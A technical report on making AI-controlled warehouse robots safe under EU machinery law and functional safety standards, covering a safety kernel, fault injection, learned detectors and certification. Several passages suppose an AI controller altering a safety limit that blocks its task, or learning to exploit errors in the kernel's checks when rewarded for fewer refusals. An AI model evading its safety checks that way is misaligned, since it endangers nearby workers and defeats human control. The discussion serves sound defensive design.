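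The details may come from CENELEC's draft standard prEN 50742, *Safety of machinery* (2025), which completed its public enquiry in February 2026. It defines corruption as an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could create a hazard. A firmware update or a changed calibration counts as an intervention, but normal operation, such as opening a safety gate, does not. By the same reasoning, a motion command from the AI controller would be normal operation, and a new gripper length would be an intervention.

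An AI controller that can run programs on the robot's computer might change a limit that interferes with its task. The kernel should therefore store its settings where the controller has no write access, even if the manufacturer trusts the model.

The PFH calculation cannot include security. As CENELEC notes in the draft, nobody can predict the probability that someone will exploit a weakness, so the designer has to assess how an exploit would affect the safety functions. The guide chapter on tampering that the Commission's expert group endorsed in November may still change, according to IBF Solutions.

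### Testing with injected faults

Ordinary tests show how the kernel works when its hardware and inputs are sound. In fault injection, an established practice for safety controllers, testers deliberately cause a fault and check whether the robot stops in time.

| Injected fault | Required response |
|---|---|
| Freeze the kernel's program | The drives brake when the last approval expires |
| Replay an old scanner message that shows an empty aisle | The kernel rejects the message and withholds approval |
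| Alter one bit in a stored speed limit | A check of the stored data fails and the robot stops |
| Change the result from one processor | The comparison fails and the robot stops |
| Overload the memory connection | The check finishes on time or the approval expires |
| Send a command with a missing or infinite value | The kernel refuses it |
| Block one of two stop outputs | The other output stops the robot, which then cannot restart |

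To show with 95% confidence that the kernel detects at least 99% of dangerous faults, testers need to inject about 300 randomly chosen ones and have the kernel detect them all. The result applies only to the kinds of fault they inject and does not cover mistakes in the specification, such as a rule that doesn't account for the robot reversing.

Testers should also replace the AI controller with a program that searches for the most dangerous commands. The kernel's guarantee has to hold for every sequence of commands, and the AI controller may never send the ones that would expose a fault. The results also remain useful when the manufacturer changes the model.

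### Section 1.2.1 and the defined task

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers the safety and reliability of control systems. Some of its requirements apply to all machinery, and others only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Whether a frozen model makes a robot self-evolving is disputed, so a cautious manufacturer would meet both sets of requirements.

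| Requirement in section 1.2.1 | Applies to | How a kernel could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand expected stresses and foreseeable attacks | All machinery | Tested hardware and signed software |
| No hazard from faults or errors in the control logic | All machinery | Fault detection and approvals that expire |
| No hazardous changes to settings or rules by the machine or its operators, including during learning | All machinery | Limits from the risk assessment that neither the AI controller nor an operator can loosen |
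| A log of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload | All machinery | Protected storage, with a copy outside the robot |
| No actions beyond the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machinery | Boundaries on position, load and gripper release |
| Data on safety-related decisions, kept for one year | Self-evolving machinery | A record of each refusal or change and the inputs behind it |
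| The machine can be corrected at all times to keep it safe | Self-evolving machinery | A stop that the AI controller cannot block, and a way to restore an earlier version |

The rule on settings still lets a robot learn. For example, it could learn a better way to grip a crate, but it could not learn to come closer to people than the kernel permits.

At 50 decisions a second and 200 bytes each, the decision log of a robot in continuous use would grow by about 315 GB a year. Recording only refusals and changed commands, with a few seconds of data before each, would take far less space, but it would leave out the wrongly approved motions that investigators would most want to examine after an accident. A manufacturer could keep a brief record of every decision and add the full inputs for refusals, collisions and protective stops.

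The defined task is the hardest requirement for a general-purpose robot to meet, because its user can ask it in ordinary speech to do almost anything. The kernel can meet the movement space requirement fairly easily by keeping the base within mapped aisles and braking before the arm crosses a boundary.

Suppose the manufacturer defines the task as carrying closed crates of up to 10 kg between the shelves and the packing bench. The kernel can check the route, the weight and where the gripper opens. Without learned perception, it cannot distinguish a crate from a fire extinguisher of the same weight. If the manufacturer instead defines the task as handling objects in the warehouse, the task includes almost everything the robot does there. The risk assessment would then have to cover every object in the building, including knives and bottles of acid.

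As a possible compromise, the warehouse's ordering system could issue a permit for each job, specifying a pick-up shelf, a destination and a maximum weight. The kernel would let the robot travel only from that shelf to the destination, and let the gripper release only at the destination. A simple program could check these places and weights, but the object's identity would remain unchecked. It is unclear whether authorities would accept this arrangement.

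### When an update needs a new assessment

Whether a change requires reassessment depends on which part changes and whether a safety function relies on it. The following table is inferred from the general rules, because no standard covers these cases for a kernel.

| Change | Arrangement A | Arrangement B | Arrangement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI controller | Check that the risk assessment still covers its tasks, loads and speeds | The same, and check that no kernel limit was tuned to the old model | As for B, but reassess the safety function if the kernel uses part of the replaced model to detect people |
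| New kernel version | Check that it still cannot disturb the certified functions | Reassess the affected parts of the safety function | As for B |
| Retrained person detector | Check that it can still only slow or stop the robot | Does not arise | Reassess the safety function |

Arrangement A therefore suits a company that updates its model every month. Even with this arrangement, a new model can change the risks without altering any safety function. If the new model lets the robot fetch knives, the contact limits set for blunt crates no longer cover what the robot carries.

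Ferraro and colleagues point out that ISO 10218-1 requires robot makers to provide instructions for any tests needed after hardware or software changes that can affect safety functions. For a robot with a safety kernel, these tests could include injecting a short set of faults after every update.

A separate legal question is whether a change is a "substantial modification", which gives the person who makes it the duties of a manufacturer. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, the old directive gave little guidance on this. The new regulation sets three conditions, all of which must apply:

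1. The change happens after the machine is sold or first used, and the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or to take further measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose the warehouse operator installs another company's model so that the robot can lift crates overhead. The change is a substantial modification if the robot now needs a counterweight to keep it from tipping over, or if the new model takes it into an area where it needs an extra scanner connected to the safety controller. If the new model only makes the robot clumsier and the existing scanners are still sufficient, the third condition is not met, even though people may face a slightly higher risk.

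The third condition is an odd test for software because it depends on the type of remedy a change requires, and the danger may come from behaviour that no extra guard would correct. A change that requires only a lower speed limit might fall outside the definition, however dangerous it would be without that limit. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded "slow progress" on guidance about substantial modification after two meetings.

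The manufacturer's own planned updates are not substantial modifications, but they must still meet safety requirements. The regulation treats foreseen digital changes as part of a machine's lifetime and requires protective measures against risks throughout that lifetime. Because a promise to "improve the model" is too vague to assess in advance, the manufacturer could set limits that every future version must respect, such as top speed, load and permitted objects, and specify the tests each version must pass.

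An importer or distributor who changes a product in a way that might affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if the change is not substantial. By contrast, someone who installs a downloaded model on a home robot for their own use does not become its manufacturer, even if the modification is substantial. This exemption spares hobbyists paperwork but leaves nobody clearly responsible for assessing the modified robot.

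### Whether users would disable the kernel

People may be tempted to turn off a kernel that stops the robot too often. At 50 checks a second, or 180,000 an hour, even a low error rate can cause frequent stops. If the kernel wrongly refuses one check in a million, the robot stops needlessly about every five and a half hours. At one in 100,000, it stops about every 33 minutes. Workers can see why a light curtain has stopped a machine, but a refusal based on a calculated path may seem arbitrary.

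The regulation requires protective devices that are "not easy to by-pass", and its definition of foreseeable misuse includes readily predictable human behaviour, so a manufacturer cannot simply blame a worker who bypasses the kernel. Removing the off switch helps, but workers may get around the kernel in other ways, such as entering a shorter gripper length or leaving the robot in a maintenance mode. The manufacturer may also be tempted to loosen the limits after complaints, which would affect every robot it has sold.

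If someone disables the kernel in arrangement A, the certified scanners still stop the robot. In arrangement B, disabling it removes the protection, so the drives must not move unless the kernel permits it.

A well-designed kernel can avoid many of these stops by slowing the arm before a full stop becomes necessary. It can also resume automatically when this is safe and show the reason for each refusal. The braking filter that Römer and colleagues tested, for example, hardly affected task success. Training the AI controller to avoid refusals can also help, but a controller rewarded for fewer refusals might learn to exploit errors in the kernel's checks.

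The objection is a good reason to measure needless refusals in a trial before sale and to treat a high rate as a safety defect. It does not justify leaving the kernel out, because a robot that relies only on its scanners will also stop often if its AI controller keeps steering towards people. The maintenance mode needs as much attention as the refusal rate, because workers will sometimes have to move the robot while a safeguard is off. The regulation allows this only under conditions such as reduced risk and a control that someone has to keep pressing.

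## Using a learned model inside a safety function

Suppose the warehouse robot's arm moves past someone at the packing bench with a sponge in its gripper, and a minute later with a knife. A kernel that checks only position, speed and force receives the same numbers both times. It also cannot tell a cup of boiling water from a cup of cold water.

The designer can make the kernel treat every object as a knife, the worst case, but this slows the robot. The energy limits given earlier were 0.49 J for blunt contact with a hand and 0.02 J for a sharp edge that traps a hand. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could therefore move at 0.31 m/s with the sponge but only 0.06 m/s with the knife. At the knife's speed, a 1.5 m swing with the sponge takes 24 seconds instead of 5. Arrangement C, in which the kernel relies on learned perception, is attractive because a model that reliably recognised the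 sponge would save most of that time.

Some of these hazards can be detected without a learned model. An infrared thermometer, for example, can detect that a cup is hot. But no comparably simple sensor can recognise a blade, or a bottle of drain cleaner that the robot is about to put down next to a toddler.

### How well current models recognise hazards

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which following an instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. No task could be completed safely, so the right response was to refuse. They worded each instruction three ways and tested twelve general vision-language models, which steered an arm by issuing motion commands, and eight vision-language-action models, which control the arm directly.

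The researchers also showed the general models the same scenes and asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |
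| π0.5, a vision-language-action model | Not asked | 0% | 19% |
| π0.5 after extra training on harmless tasks | Not asked | 0% | 35% |

Most models recognised far more hazards when asked than when acting. When asked, GPT-6 Astra identified closing the microwave as risky, but when it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat and still hit the cat. In about half of all harmful episodes, the general models' notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The general models did worst on poisoning tasks, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, where they caused harm in 61% of episodes. Reminding them that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm across all hazards from 37% to 30%.

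π0.5 had a low harm rate mostly because it failed at the tasks, and it caused more harm once it had learned to do them. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined this effect in *HazardArena* with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement but differ in danger, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. They trained four vision-language-action models on only the safe versions. As the models got better at these, they also completed more of the dangerous versions, and tests on a real robot arm showed the same pattern.

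Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies. An external vision-language model that could block actions had its own blind spots. Training on examples of refusal taught the robot to react to superficial patterns, so it failed when safe and dangerous versions of a situation looked or sounded alike.

The answers to the direct question are more relevant here, because a safety function would probably use a separate model to judge danger. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified 98.9% of the hazardous instructions as risky. If a robot received one such instruction a day, a 1.1% miss rate would mean a failure about once every three months. That is 4.6×10⁻⁴ failures per hour, about 460 times the highest rate permitted for PL d. The score may also overstate how well the model distinguishes hazardous instructions from safe ones, because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous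 instructions, and a model that labelled everything risky would have scored 100%.

These results also leave out hazards such as a cup of boiling water, because objects in Chang and colleagues' simulator have no temperature or contents. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark with 66 basic scenarios, includes unsafe closeness to heat among its 13 categories.

### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts the cases

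The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 gives an example scheme for classifying AI in safety-related systems, first by how the system uses the AI. The right-hand column below applies the scheme's levels to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make the function's decisions | A learned person detector that triggers the protective stop |
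| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A network that checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes part of the kernel's decision logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model that suggests test cases for the kernel |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned detector that slows the robot before the scanner has to stop it |
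| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | The AI controller, if the designer separates it well enough |

The second question is how far existing safety methods apply to the technology. Developers can apply existing standards in full to class I technology. For class II, they need additional methods to cover what the standards miss. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods when it published the report in January 2024.

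The technology class and usage level together determine what is allowed. Class I technology can be used at any level under existing rules. Class II needs a suitable set of extra requirements at every level from A1 to C. Class III is acceptable only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the model may continue to learn in use, so a detector at any other level has to stay frozen, however "self-evolving" is eventually interpreted in EU law.

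Parts of one component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, because an assessor can review them like any other code. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

A model's class depends largely on whether developers can specify what it has to do. ISO/IEC gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, which leaves unclear whether someone in a wheelchair counts. A person detector for one warehouse might reach class II if its developers can list the postures, clothing, distances and lighting it must handle. A model that has to decide whether any object is dangerous in any situation seems closer to class III, because nobody can list every object and situation.

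### Whether the AI controller is really outside

A vision-language-action model is probably class III, so the warehouse robot's AI controller has to qualify for level D. This is difficult because ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and a controller that keeps steering towards people has that effect.

Suppose a new controller raises the number of protective stops from 10 to 60 an hour. If the stop function has a category 2 structure and relies on frequent testing, it needs a test every 0.6 seconds instead of every 3.6. The brakes may also wear faster. The designer can make a good case for level D by showing that the stop function still meets its requirements at the highest stop rate the controller could cause. A separate computer and protected memory are not enough by themselves to justify level D.

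The same difficulty can arise with an AI system that only gives information. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its model at level D because the model helps operators track leaking gas, while an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. But if a wrong prediction led operators to wait too long, the shutdown system would have to act more often, which looks more like level C.

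### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets two tables in the standard's software part as advising against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test. SIL 2 is the default level for a robot's protective stop.

That reading may be too broad. The table entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests that it covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, not every use of a neural network. Still, the 2010 edition contains little guidance for assessing a learned person detector. ISO/IEC notes that the entry is under review.

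The third edition will refer to the classes in TR 5469. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes class I software, and class II software if developers meet the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it says only that a safety integrity level can apply to the hardware running the software. This would let a maker claim SIL 2 for a processor without showing anything about the model's outputs, so buyers will need to check whether a certificate covers the processor or the model.

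The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, which covers software, lists all three classes and refers to the same two AI documents. The two drafts therefore seem inconsistent on class III, though the final texts may resolve this. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

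TS 22440 will have three parts. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 contains requirements that developers are meant to use together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples. Like TR 5469, the series covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system, and AI as a development tool. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* says a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

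Publishing TS 22440 will not settle the legal position in Europe. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes a path from technical report to technical specification, then to a European standard and finally to a harmonised standard, and TS 22440 is only the second step. Robot makers who follow ISO 13849-1 will also have to wait for its committee, or the robot committee, to adopt the new rules.

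### How much testing would be enough

If a learned detector cannot meet the usual software requirements, its maker might try to prove its reliability by running it for long enough. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate λ. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 5%, which gives

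**T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ**

| Rate to demonstrate | Hours without a dangerous failure | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for PL b | 0.3 million | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour, the limit for PL d | 3 million | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for PL e | 30 million | 3.4 years |

A single dangerous failure during the PL d test would raise the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 198 days.

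A fleet of 1,000 robots could collect the required hours in 125 days, but only if the software and the conditions stay the same throughout. If the company retrains the detector every month, each version collects only 720,000 hours. Without any failures, that supports a claimed failure rate of about 4.2×10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the range for PL b. Hours collected in summer are weak evidence for winter, when workers wear thick coats and the loading dock is dark by four. ISO/IEC likewise states that statistical evidence in general assumes test data that resemble the data the system meets in use.

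Testing in an empty aisle also gives little evidence that the model detects people reliably. If ten people an hour cross the robot's path, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means missing at most one person in 10 million. A test to show this would need 30 million encounters without a miss.

Published accuracy figures fall far short of what PL d requires. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) trained a neural network to decide who may enter a hazardous area, and tried to follow ISO 13849-1 as far as possible. The network's best accuracy was 97%, with a small group of people in a controlled setting. At that accuracy, even if only a tenth of the errors were dangerous, ten encounters an hour would produce 0.03 dangerous errors per hour, which is 30,000 times the PL d limit.

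A detector can examine several images of the same person, which helps if the errors are independent. With a 3% chance of a miss in each image, the chance of missing someone in five images in a row would be about 2 in 100 million. But a worker kneeling behind a crate in dark clothes may be equally hard to see in all five.

Learned systems fit ISO 13849-1 poorly, probably mainly because assessors have no way to know what a network will do with an image that nobody has tested. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson attribute the poor fit partly to randomness, saying that the same input can give a learned system different outputs. However, ISO/IEC notes that many trained systems always give the same output for the same input.

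To find the detector's misses, a company could run it alongside a certified scanner, without letting the detector control anything, and record each time the scanner detects someone the detector has missed. This is safe and produces useful data, but it doesn't reveal people whom both systems miss. It also provides little information about hazards the scanner cannot detect, which are the main reason for wanting a learned model.

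### Other ways to build a case

Testing can be shorter if the safety function does not depend entirely on one network. TR 5469 describes several such designs, and each replaces part of the testing with an assumption that the maker must justify.

Diverse sensors can compensate for each other's failures. Suppose a camera system misses one person in 1,000 and an ultrasonic sensor misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, together they miss one person in 10 million, which is just enough in the example above. But if the ultrasonic sensor fails in 1% of the cases the camera misses, together they miss one in 100,000. Two neural networks trained on the same images are likely to share even more failures. ISO/IEC therefore recommends varying the development teams, labelling rules, training data and hardware as well as the sensors.

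A simple checker can limit what the learned detector decides. For example, the checker could compare distance measurements with a map of the empty aisle, and the robot would treat anything not on the map as a person, regardless of the network's output. The checker is easy to examine because it does not have to recognise anything, but it will stop the robot for every misplaced box. If the network can override the checker to prevent those stops, safety depends on the network again.

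Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has developed a different kind of monitor that looks for individual body parts as well as whole people. It can find someone who is mostly hidden, but recognising a hand in an image is much harder to verify than comparing distances.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data, such as an image of a person in a costume or one taken through a frosted lens. When it finds one, the robot can slow down or switch to a conventional safeguard. The detector cannot rely on the network's confidence alone, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. At ten images a second, a detector that raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000 would interrupt the robot every 100 seconds on average. If it catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs, it reduces the resulting failures only by a factor of ten.

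**A limited operating domain** reduces the situations the evidence has to cover. The warehouse could restrict the robot's learned detector to well-lit aisles closed to visitors. A hotel has fewer such options. According to a standard for sensors that protect people, described by BSI, sensors in public places may need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as the people using them.

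For object recognition, the limit could be a list of 50 approved items, each photographed from many angles. The robot would handle anything else at the speed set for a knife. The dangerous error would be mistaking a knife for an approved item, and testers can search for that error deliberately. ISO/IEC suggests including rare but serious events in the test data more often than they occur in reality. Testers then have to correct for this when they estimate the failure rate.

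All these measures need maintenance after sale. Myklebust and colleagues list steps that AI in a safety function needs but existing safety standards do not cover, including preparing data, watching for changes in the inputs and deciding when to retrain. They propose that a person supervise the monitoring and any updates. Human supervision suits decisions about retraining, but a person cannot intervene in the half second in which a robot has to stop.

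### Certified products

At least one neural-network person detector has a functional safety certificate. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced that the Czech company's camera sensor, NeuraSafe, had reached SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. Brno Region describes the system as a small box containing a camera and a computer that runs the network. The Czech trade magazine Technický týdeník reports that the machine slows down or stops when someone enters a risky zone.

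The certificate shows that a learned detector can pass some form of functional safety assessment. But a SIL 1 sensor limits a robot's whole protective stop to SIL 1, one level below the default. That level might be enough for a small Class I robot if the finished application does not require more. Invanta says it is working on higher levels. Its announcement names no certifying body and gives no detection rate, so a buyer should ask for the certificate and check what the assessors tested, in what conditions and with what kinds of people.

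Other certificates cover different requirements. LUIS, a German camera maker, announced in March 2025 that its AI camera for construction machines had passed tests under GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71, two sets of principles used by the construction industry's accident insurer. Passing these tests does not by itself establish a performance level for stopping a robot.

The ultrasonic sensor ADAR, from the Norwegian company Sonair, reaches PL d with a category 2 structure, according to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026). All About Industries gives its rate of dangerous failures as below 1.5×10⁻⁷ per hour. Neither source describes it as using machine learning. It is more relevant as a complement to a learned camera system, because it works in three dimensions and does not depend on light. The sensor could provide the certified protection, and the camera could help identify the object.

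### Whether to admit learned components

Supporters of learned components argue that these components can detect more than conventional sensors do. A flat laser scanner misses an arm above its beam, and it triggers a stop for a pallet just as it does for a person. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype camera system that distinguishes people from other things and is meant to outperform light barriers. If the rules exclude such systems, people remain exposed to hazards that no certified sensor can recognise, and robots stop unnecessarily for boxes.

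Opponents can point out that integrators know a scanner's limits and can allow for them in the separation distance. A neural network might detect hands in almost every test and then miss one in a patterned glove, and nobody can calculate an allowance for that. People may also trust a system that appears to understand its surroundings, and stand closer to it than they would to a machine they think cannot see them.

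Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. In arrangement A, the learned model can only make the robot more cautious, so it needs little proof, and the designer claims no credit for it in the risk assessment. The robot industry could adopt such models now. The case against learned models is strong when the model can relax a limit, for example by letting the arm move five times as fast when it recognises a sponge. A wrong answer then removes protection that people would otherwise have.

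Caution alone does not make hazardous objects acceptable. If the robot's ordinary speed is safe only for blunt objects, a model that slows it for knives is part of a safety function. The robot must then either move slowly with every object or have another way to keep dangerous objects out of its gripper.

For many objects, changing the design is easier than proving that a model can recognise them. A cup with a locking lid is much less likely to scald someone, even if the model wrongly classifies it as empty. Workers can put knives in closed sheaths before the robot carries them, and a warehouse can keep acid in a locked cabinet that the robot cannot open. These measures make the robot less versatile, but they still work when the model is wrong.
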